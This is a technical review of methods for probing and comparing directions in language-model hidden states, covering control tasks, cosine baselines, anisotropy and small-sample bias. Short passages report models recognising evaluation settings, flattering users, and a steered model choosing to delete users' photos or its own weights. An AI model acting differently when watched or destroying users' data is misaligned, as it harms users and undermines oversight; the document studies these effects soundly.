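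*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that how well a linear probe for truth generalises depends on the layer and the task. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random true item scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

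The early layers appear to contain mainly a direction that separates true from false but flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with 10% for a general direction that ignores negation. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. An earlier study had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues attribute that result to the model being halfway through this change. They also found that truth directions became much less reliable when checking a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

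Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others. These probes were barely better than guessing (AUROC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to please the user, or when the user had asked for lies, so that a true statement broke the instructions. Yet a single probe trained on all of these datasets worked well on each. The researchers then removed the general directions and found others that worked almost only within one domain.

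Adding these domain-specific directions to the model's hidden states also made it more confident in correct answers, whereas adding the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The direction that generalises best is therefore not necessarily the one the model relies on. The existence of both kinds of direction also helps explain the earlier disagreement. Many directions separate any one dataset, so a probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, or transfer even when there are domain-specific directions too.

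### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as what the hidden states contain. To separate the two, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

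They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags such as singular noun and past-tense verb.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large neural network can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read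 there.

Random word labels are an informative control only if the same words appear in both the training and test data. If a researcher holds out every sentence with "otter" from training, a probe cannot learn the random label for "otter", so control accuracy on that word is at chance.

A probe can be highly selective on a control task without detecting the property it is meant to test. If the animal sentences are longer than the tool sentences, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Random labels remove the link with length too, so the probe would still look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline, but it goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the hidden states encode the property.

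Low selectivity is ambiguous because a probe's score on random tags may depend partly on the hidden states, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested it was the most selective of those compared. The hidden states may identify the word, which would make random tags assigned to words easier to learn.

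*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a more basic objection. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. If the states preserve the text, a strong enough probe can recover any label that can be worked out from the text. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds structure in the states, and researchers should use the best probe available. Using such probes, the paper estimates that BERT contains at most 12% more information than the control.

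The argument against restricting the probe is correct if the question is how much information the states contain. Researchers who study geometry usually want to know how the information is arranged, so they restrict the probe to test whether a simple rule can find it. They still have to state the restriction, because whether a label can be recovered depends on the type of probe as well as on the model.

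### How far centroids avoid these problems

The nearest-centroid rule has less capacity to memorise than a trained probe because it cannot adjust its weights to fit difficult examples, but it can still memorise to some extent. If 1,000 words have vectors pointing in random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and each word is randomly given one of two labels, the rule gets about 84% of the labels right, since each word pulls its own group's centroid slightly towards itself. A linear probe can get all of them right. The centroid rule's accuracy drops towards chance when there are far more words than dimensions, but with few items both methods can reach high accuracy on random labels.

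Any average difference between the groups, whether in length, topic or punctuation, becomes part of the class-mean direction, so centroids do not protect against confounds in the labels. Trained probes will similarly use anything that separates two sets of items, as Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability*, which looks for signs that models have seen test questions during training. He therefore requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the texts, in addition to shuffled labels.

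Papers do not always make clear which kind of direction they use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use the term "linear probe" for the average hidden-state difference over 16 pairs of prompts, one about talking to a real user and the other about talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, this direction separated real user conversations from prompts in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. These texts also differ in topic and style, which could account for some of the separation. The probe's score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested (correlations below 0.19), but adding the direction to the hidden states could make such mentions more frequent or explicit.

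### Controls that keep position intact

A better control preserves the suspected confound and randomises everything else. In the data from Mehrafarin and Konstas, hidden states from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. Ordinary label shuffling would not reveal this, because it also destroys the link between position and success.

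They used two controls instead. The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate but randomises which questions succeed there. The table shows average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
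|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position alone has some predictive value, but far too little to explain the results. The average gain over the within-position control was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and the gain was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The weakest result was for Qwen on questions about causes, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.524 and the gain was 0.042.

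The within-position control does not rule out other confounds, such as question difficulty. Shuffling labels across questions breaks the link between a question's difficulty and its success rate, so a probe that detected easy questions would also beat this control. Testing for that would require shuffling labels within each question.

Choosing different examples can sometimes remove a confound. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a video model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. When all the "not enough" clips came from before the relevant moment, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. When those clips came from both before and after that moment, the AUROC fell to 0.527.

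A stricter test paired each clip with two questions, only one of which could be answered from the clip, and each question with two clips. Any score based on the clip alone then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the probe reached 0.727. For animals and tools, pairs of sentences containing "crane" that differ only in context would provide a similar test.

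## Cosine similarity between directions

Researchers who have found directions for several labels often compare them by cosine similarity. They read a high cosine as a sign that the labels share one concept, and a cosine near 0 as a sign of independent axes. But unrelated labels can also give a cosine as high as 0.6, and related ones can give a cosine near 0. So if the direction from tools to animals has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction from plastic flowers to real ones, that alone doesn't show that the model represents both differences as "alive". The value to expect depends on how unevenly the states vary, which group each direction starts from, and how the researcher defines an angle.

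### Chance cosines

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine of 0. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. With 768 dimensions, as in BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2, this is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.3 would be more than eight standard deviations from 0. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives the same scale for vectors whose coordinates are independent and average zero.

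Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes large cosines more common. Suppose two vectors are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance S. Their dot product has variance trace(S²), and the squared length of each averages trace(S). The variance of their cosine is therefore roughly:

trace(S²) / (trace S)² = 1/D

Here D is the effective dimension, the number of equally varying directions that would give the same concentration of variance. If D is 20, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.22, even if the states have thousands of dimensions, so a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable. The formula is only approximate for small D, because the lengths of the vectors then vary a lot.

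This wider range also applies to class-mean directions. If a researcher splits a set of sentences into two groups at random, the difference between the group averages is a random vector with the same pattern of variation as the sentences. The cosine between directions from two such splits varies around 0 by about 1/√D. Researchers can measure this variation by shuffling the labels many times and comparing the resulting directions, which is more reliable than assuming 1/√d.

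### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Raw hidden states tend to have high cosines with one another, even for unrelated words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between random words in each layer of three models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. A raw cosine should therefore be compared with the average for random words in the same layer. If that average is 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average pair of random words.

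The cosines are high because the states share an offset from the origin. If each state is a common mean μ plus a deviation, and the deviations have total variance V, two unrelated states have an average cosine of about |μ|²/(|μ|² + V). An average of 0.6 means |μ|² is 1.5 times V, and an average of 0.99 means it is 99 times V.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few dimensions account for most of this effect. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine. They then removed the three dimensions with the largest contributions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones across 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

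| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | R² after removing three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.15 |
| word2vec (static) | 0.13 | 3% | 0.99 |
| GloVe (static) | 0.10 | 11% | 0.95 |

Removing 3 of the 768 dimensions in the late layers of the transformers largely changes which pairs look similar, whereas in the static embeddings the same pairs look similar with or without the three dimensions.

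The dimensions that dominate cosine may matter little to the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and found that zeroing the dominant ones in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted words. These dimensions often took unusual values at full stops or at the first token of the text. A cosine between last-token states could therefore mostly reflect whether the texts end in a full stop.

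Subtracting the average state removes the shared offset, so random pairs have an average cosine near 0, but it does not change how much each dimension varies. After Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean, one to three dimensions still accounted for most of the differences in cosine in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. When they also divided each dimension by its standard deviation, the cosines agreed more closely with human ratings of word similarity in all four models, except in the early layers of BERT.

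Whitening also removes correlations between dimensions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tried it on a popular test for social bias, which compares cosines between, for example, people's names and pleasant or unpleasant words. Across ten versions of the test and seven models, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of cases, and it made some measured biases larger and others smaller. For the most anisotropic models, it also improved scores on word-similarity benchmarks. This is some reason to trust the whitened results more, although agreement with human ratings of similarity does not guarantee a better measure of bias.

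Subtracting the mean does not change a class-mean direction, because the same vector is subtracted from both centroids and cancels in their difference. Dimensions with very large variance are still a problem, because they reduce D and widen the range of cosines expected by chance.

Subtracting the mean can mislead researchers who compare only a few group averages. The centred vectors add up to zero, so if N of them have equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(N − 1), whatever they represent, as with the class means in neural collapse. If the lengths differ, this value is only approximate. The effect is negligible for thousands of tokens, but for three vectors of equal length the average must be −0.5, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the model represents the groups as opposites.

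### The effect of the reference group

A class-mean direction depends on both the group it starts from and the group it points to. Two directions that start from the same group tend to look similar even when the groups they point to have nothing in common.

Take three unrelated groups, A, B and a neutral group N. Let a, b and n be the deviations of their centroids from a common centre. Suppose the deviations are independent and each has an expected squared length of V. The dot product of the directions from N to A and from N to B is:

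(a − n)·(b − n) = a·b − a·n − n·b + |n|²

The first three terms average zero and the last averages V. Each direction has an expected squared length of 2V, so the cosine is about V/2V = 0.5. Geometrically, three unrelated points in a space with many dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the angle at each corner is about 60°, and cos 60° = 0.5.

The expected cosine is higher if the neutral group deviates more than the other groups do. If its expected squared deviation is V_N instead of V, the cosine becomes V_N/(V + V_N). A neutral group with four times the squared deviation of the others gives 0.8, and one with a quarter of it gives 0.2. Neutral sentences often differ from emotional ones in topic, length and style, and these differences enter both directions. Researchers can use a different half of the neutral sentences for each direction so that the two don't share sampling error,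 but any real difference between neutral sentences and all the others remains.

Measuring each group from the average of all groups lowers their cosines. With K unrelated groups, the average cosine is about −1/(K − 1), as for any centred vectors. If three centroids form an equilateral triangle, their directions from its centre are 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5. The same centroids can therefore look related or opposed, depending only on the reference point.

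### The Pain Axis study

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain rather than fear or general unpleasantness. They used 25 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, and 14 had further training to follow instructions.

Their main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological, social, moral (such as being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations, and neutral statements such as "The train enters the station." The dataset has two versions, one with a rigid template and one in more natural language. The researchers added "I feel:"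 to each sentence and recorded the hidden state at the colon.

The pain direction was calculated by subtracting the average of all five control categories from the average of all five pain categories, then removing the components of this difference along the main directions in which control sentences varied. Together, those directions explained half of the controls' variance. The layer for each model was chosen by cross-validation.

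On held-out sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 for natural language and 0.85 to 0.94 for the template. Small models did about as well as large ones, and static word embeddings also separated the sentences fairly well. Sentences about injuries that did not hurt scored below pain sentences but above all other controls, so the direction partly reflects injury.

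A direction for unpleasantness might also separate most of these sentences from the controls, so good separation does not show that pain has its own axis. To test this, the study compared the pain direction with directions for the controls. The pain direction had an average cosine of +0.12 with fear and +0.21 with negative emotion, whereas fear and negative emotion had a cosine of +0.68 with each other. This looks like strong evidence that pain lies outside a cluster of negative feelings.

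However, the fear and negative-emotion directions each started from the neutral sentences, while the pain direction started from the pool of all five controls, including fear and negative emotion. Suppose pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events all share a component of unpleasantness. Three of the five control categories then contain it, so subtracting the average of all five removes 60% of it from the pain direction. The fear and negative-emotion directions keep all of it, and they also share whatever is unusual about the neutral sentences.

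For the second version of the paper, Berg recalculated the cosines with the same starting point for every direction:

| Pair of directions | Original method | All from neutral | All from pooled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | +0.12 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
| Pain and negative emotion | +0.21 | +0.77 | +0.14 |
| Pain in natural language and in the template | +0.60 | +0.92 | +0.80 |

The recalculation covers 23 models and leaves out the two Gemma 3 27B models, whose data contained invalid values. Tagliabue and colleagues now state that the original pain directions are "orthogonalized against those controls by construction", and they accept that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion. They still claim that something distinct remains after they remove this component, and that it is consistent across models.

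The higher cosines do not directly measure shared meaning either. Directions from one group to two others would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the three groups were unrelated, so the +0.58 between pain and fear could come largely from their common starting point. Comparisons between pairs with the same starting point are more informative. With neutral as the starting point, negative emotion had a cosine of +0.77 with pain and +0.66 with fear. By that measure, pain belongs to the negative cluster at least as much as fear does.

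Better evidence for a distinct component comes from 420 short conversations that the researchers did not use to build the pain direction. In some, the user insulted, rejected or threatened the model, and in others the user was suffering. On a standardised scale, the conversations with harm aimed at the model averaged +0.43 on the pain direction, while those with user suffering averaged −0.60. On the fear direction, the conversations with user suffering scored higher (+0.38 against +0.16).

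Fear and negative emotion lower the score on the pain direction, which might produce some of this contrast. The different content of the two sets of conversations could also contribute. To test these explanations, the researchers rewrote 60 conversations so that users aimed the same insults and criticism at themselves. Pain scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of conversation. Fear and negative emotion also fell, though by much less, so an increase in either cannot explain the lower pain scores. The direction therefore appears to reflect more than wording or general negativity. But the target of an insult affects many things besides pain, so this result does not show that the direction measures pain.

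### The choice of inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The usual dot product gives every dimension equal weight. The idea that concepts are directions does not require the dot product, as Yao and colleagues point out, but every cosine depends on which inner product is used.

Suppose two class-mean directions are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and hidden states have a standard deviation of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine between the directions is 0.88. Whitening changes them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. The first cosine suggests that the classes share one concept, while the second suggests that they lie on independent axes.

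Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. A word's language and the gender of the person it refers to are one such pair, since "king" can change to "queen" or to "roi". In the form given by *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the inner product of two concept directions u and v is:

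uᵀ M v

Here M is the inverse covariance of the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Using M is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that independent concepts can be nearly perpendicular under this rule without the rule capturing meaning. They criticise Park and colleagues' later paper on categories and hierarchies, which reports perpendicular directions and regular shapes formed by groups of concepts. The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong shows that random sets of words form the same shapes. After whitening, even untrained output vectors have the same geometry.

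Perpendicularity after whitening is weak evidence that two directions are independent, as the chance formula shows. Whitening makes the vectors vary equally in every direction, which raises the effective dimension to the full number of dimensions. Almost any two unrelated directions are then nearly perpendicular, even meaningless ones. For the same reason, a clearly positive cosine is more informative after whitening than before, provided the researcher had enough data to estimate the covariance well. The critique therefore weakens claims that directions are independent more than claims that they are similar.

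Comparing a probe's weights with a class-mean direction is also difficult because they respond differently to a change of units. If a researcher doubles the scale of one dimension, the class-mean difference doubles there, while the equivalent probe's weight halves. Yao and colleagues conclude that a cosine between the two is meaningful only for a stated inner product. They also warn against reading much into cosines between queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions attention draws information from. Stretching the queries along one dimension and shrinking the keys to compensate can change the angles among the keys without changing any of the model's outputs.

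Another option is to derive the inner product from the model's output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures a small change to a hidden state by how much it changes the probabilities of the next token. For a small change δ, the divergence between the old and new probabilities is about:

½ δᵀ G δ

The matrix G combines how strongly the later layers pass on changes in each direction with how strongly those changes affect the probabilities. Picozzi compared the change predicted using G with the measured change in 99 tests on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

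A cosine calculated with G measures how similarly two small changes affect the next-token probabilities. G depends on the text the model is processing, but averaging it over many texts gives a more general measure. The formula is also accurate only for small changes, and the vectors researchers add are often too large.

### Whether cosine predicts shared effects

If two directions represent the same concept, adding either one to the hidden states should have a similar effect. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested this in three models that generate text and images. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad or large versus small, they computed one direction from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images. They then added the text direction while the model generated images, and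 the image direction while it generated text.

Directions can be similar even when the states themselves are far apart. In the middle layers of UniAR, one of the three models, the average states for happy and sad images were less than a tenth as far apart as those for happy images and happy sentences. Yet in the same layers, the sad-to-happy directions from text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. The researchers compared such values with a random baseline of ±0.03, which is about right for directions spread evenly over thousands of dimensions but too narrow if the states vary mostly in a few directions. With an effective dimension of 20, a cosine of 0.47 would still be notable, but 0.14, the lowest value they count as clearly above the baseline, would not.

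To measure transfer, they divided the effect of the direction borrowed from the other medium by the effect of the direction from the same medium. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.38. They excluded the left-versus-right concept, which rarely worked even within one medium. The strongest correlation was 0.76, for adding text directions during image generation in UniAR. Cosine similarity is therefore a useful but fairly weak guide to transfer.

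Directions with cosines near 0 can still transfer well. In Emu3.5, the text and image directions were almost perpendicular for every concept except colour, yet the text directions had on average 1.10 times the effect of the image directions on generated images. The image directions had weak effects in that model, so this ratio overstates how well the text directions worked, but they clearly had some effect.

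Cosine similarity can misrepresent how similar two directions' effects are if the directions contain large components that later layers ignore. Suppose two directions share a component of length 1 that affects the output, and each also has its own unused component of length 3, with all three components perpendicular. Their cosine is only 1/10, but adding either one has the same effect. If they instead share an unused component of length 3, and each has its own component of length 1 that the model uses, again all perpendicular, the cosine is 9/10 and the effects may have nothing in common. A single dominant dimension like those Timkey and van Schijndel found could produce such a misleadingly high cosine.

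Tagliabue and colleagues also compared the effects of different directions. They used a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings. While adding a direction to its hidden states, they asked it to choose between two buttons with different descriptions. All the added vectors had the same length. The table shows how often the model chose the harmful button.

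| Choice | Nothing added | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

These choices do not show that the model wanted to cause harm, because on 52% of prompts it named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. The effects also appeared only within a narrow range of strengths.

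Under the original method, the pain direction had a cosine of +0.38 with sadness and +0.12 with fear, and the effects followed the same order. But those values are averages over 25 models, and two comparisons are too few to establish a trend. The size of the cosine was also a poor guide to how similar the effects were. Across ten choices, the results for sadness were close to a scaled-down copy of those for pain, with a typical difference of 7.7 percentage points after rescaling, compared with 33 for fear. But when the alternative was to turn on a lamp, sadness led the model to delete the photos only 10% of the time, about as often as a random direction did.

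## Small samples in high-dimensional spaces

The nearest-centroid rule can separate two groups of pure noise almost perfectly if the researcher tests it on the same points that formed the centroids. This false separation grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of points, so it is worst with a few dozen sentences and hidden states of several hundred dimensions or more. Testing on held-out data removes it only if the held-out items are really new and played no part in choosing the layer, axis or dimensions.

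### How noise forms two groups

Each point pulls its own group's centroid towards itself, which is how the rule got 84% of the random word labels right in the earlier example with 1,000 words. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for other samples. Take two groups, A and B, of n random points each, all from one distribution with mean zero and covariance S. The rule classifies a point x from group A correctly when this margin is positive:

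|x − c_B|² − |x − c_A|² = 2x·(c_A − c_B) + |c_B|² − |c_A|²

The centroid c_A contains x/n, so x·c_A averages trace(S)/n, while x·c_B averages zero. The two squared lengths cancel on average. The margin therefore averages 2 trace(S)/n, although nothing distinguishes the groups. Its variance is about 8 trace(S²)/n, so its average, measured in standard deviations, is:

[2 trace(S)/n] / √(8 trace(S²)/n) = √(D/(2n))

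Here D is the effective dimension from the previous section. If the margin is roughly Gaussian, the accuracy is Φ(√(D/(2n))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Points per group | D = 20 | D = 50 | D = 768 | D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 62% | 69% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 56% | 73% | 92% |

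On new points from the same distribution, the accuracy would be 50% in every cell.

A plot can mislead in the same way. If the researcher uses the class-mean direction as the horizontal axis, the averages of two groups drawn from the same distribution lie about √(2D/n) standard deviations apart. With D = 768 and 100 points per group, that is 3.9 standard deviations, which looks like two clean clusters. New points from either group would scatter around the midpoint between them.

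Researchers who want to know how large this effect is in their own data should not estimate D from the same few sentences. Twenty points vary along at most 19 independent directions, so the estimate of D cannot exceed 19, even if the true value is 768. For ten noise points per group, the formula would then predict an accuracy of at most 84%, when the real figure is close to 100%.

### Ten words per category

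Linear probes separate noise even more easily. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points however they are labelled, provided that no point lies exactly on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. A linear probe has d weights and one offset, so it can solve d + 1 equations, each setting one point's score to a value its label requires.

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed that the typical limit is about twice as high. With 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate half of all labellings of 1,538 points. The share falls steeply around this number, from 99% for 1,450 points to 6% for 1,600, according to an approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

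In a model with 768 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore always separate ten animal words from ten tool words perfectly. It can also separate the same twenty words under any of the 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, including the first ten in alphabetical order from the last ten.

This can happen even when the effective dimension D is low. The centroid rule depends on D, but separability depends on the full dimension d, because a probe without a penalty on its weights can use directions in which the states hardly vary.

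### Real differences also suffer

Small samples can distort an axis even when the difference between the groups is real. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, the true centroids lie 6 units apart and each group has variance 1 in every dimension. The true squared distance between the centroids is therefore 36, but with ten sentences per group, random error adds about 2 × 1,000/10 = 200 to the estimate. The estimated class-mean direction has a cosine of only 0.39 with the true one. If two researchers each collected ten new sentences per group from these same groups, their estimated directions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with each other.

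The rule would still classify about 87% of new sentences correctly, because small errors in many dimensions largely cancel out. Good held-out accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable axis. With 100 sentences per group, accuracy rises to 99% and the cosine between the two researchers' directions rises to 0.64. Splitting the sentences in half and comparing the directions from each half is an easy way to check for this problem.

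Hall and Pham (2010) showed in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* that a corrected centroid rule is accurate when the squared distance between the true centroids, measured in units of the variance per dimension, is large compared with √(d/n). This applies when the difference between the centroids is spread over all the dimensions and there are more dimensions (d) than points (n). They also proved that no other classifier can improve on this rate.

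### The leave-one-out trap

With few items, researchers often hold out one at a time, compute the centroids from the rest, and repeat this for every item. This avoids the inflated accuracy but biases accuracy downward. The expected squared distance from a new noise point to the average of k others is trace(S) × (1 + 1/k), since an average of fewer points is noisier. If both groups have n items, the held-out item's own centroid averages n − 1 points and the other averages n, so its own centroid is further away on average, by trace(S)/(n(n − 1)) in squared distance.

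On noise with D = 768, leave-one-out accuracy is about 16% with five items per group, 37% with ten and 46% with twenty. A researcher who got 50% with five items per group might report that the model does not represent the distinction, even though 50% is far above the noise score. Cosine similarity has the same problem if the researcher first centres the states on the midpoint between the centroids, because it then gives the same assignments as plain distance.

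Groups of different sizes cause a similar bias even on new data. With ten animal sentences, 40 tool sentences and D = 768, the rule would assign 99.8% of new noise points to the tools. If 80% of the test points are labelled as tools, its accuracy would be about 80%, even though the points are only noise. Averaging the accuracies for the two groups would instead give about 50%, which is chance. Hall and Pham's correction removes the bias by subtracting each group's estimated total variance, divided by the group's size, from the squared distance to its centroid.

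Trained probes have a related problem. Removing one animal from a balanced set leaves tools in the majority, and a probe with little signal to use tends to predict the majority, which is wrong for the held-out animal. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested logistic regression on random data and got an average AUROC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. A dummy model that ignored the features and predicted the opposite of the average training label scored a perfect 1.

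They solve this by removing a random item of the opposite label whenever they hold one out. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Removing the second item also solves the centroid problem for groups of equal size, because both centroids are then averages of n − 1 points.

Testing on larger batches does not always help. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found AUROCs below 0.3 on random data even when they held out a tenth of the items at a time and pooled the scores. Calculating the AUROC within each batch and averaging the results avoided the bias. They also point out that the nearest-centroid rule is not subject to this bias because it does not take into account how common each label is. The difference in distances can still affect the rule.

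### Splitting by word or topic

Sharing words or topics between the training and test sets, as with the two otter sentences earlier, inflates accuracy, sometimes by a lot. For example, ten animal words and ten tool words might have vectors that are pure noise, with each word appearing in 20 sentences. Half of the variance in the hidden states comes from the word and half from the rest of the sentence. If the researcher holds out some sentences for every word, the centroid rule classifies nearly all of them correctly at D = 768, and about 86% at D = 50, only because the centroids reflect which words were in which group. If the researcher holds out whole words, accuracy falls to 50%. Holding out one word from each group at a time keeps the leave-one-out bias from returning.

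This example has 400 sentences but only 20 independent words. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating related observations as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or other. They split them at random into training and test sets. Only 25 had the label "causality", and these included seven different words, mostly "for" and "therefore". The probe found six of the eight causality items in the test set, but it could have learned "therefore" as a word without learning anything about causality.

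Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned individual words. Their comparison of BERT with random vectors cannot rule this out, because a repeated word did not get the same random vector each time. They also note that "for" often had a different label elsewhere, so memorising words would not explain all of the results. Testing the probe on words left out of its training data would be a better check.

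Related items can also push accuracy below chance. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked vision-language models 1,000 questions twice, once with the original picture and once with a black image. They trained a probe on the last text token's state to tell the two versions apart. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the probe's accuracy was 0.19, which they describe as chance, although chance is 0.5.

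The likely reason is that the image had not yet influenced the text tokens, so both versions of a question had the same hidden state but opposite labels. If one version was in the training data, the probe would learn its label and wrongly apply it to the other. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split would give exactly 0.5. *Machine Learning Classification to Identify the Stage of Brain-Computer Interface Therapy* used this kind of split for brain scans of 20 stroke patients before and after treatment, always holding out both scans from the same patient.

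### Choosing the best of many results

Reporting only the most accurate layer can mislead, even when each layer is tested properly. If the hidden states are noise and there are 40 held-out sentences, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Across 32 independent layers, the highest accuracy would average about 66%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the effect is usually smaller but still present. When Hong and Quan gave real hidden states random labels, accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 48.5% over 36 layers but ranged from 44.9% to 53.0%.

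Trying 32 layers, two token positions and three distance measures gives 192 analyses. If the labels are unrelated to the states and the threshold is p < 0.05, the expected number of false hits is 192 × 0.05 = 9.6. This number is the same if the analyses are correlated, but the hits then tend to cluster, for example in neighbouring layers, which can make them look more convincing. Testing several candidate axes, such as abstract against concrete and living against non-living, multiplies the number of analyses again. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00026.

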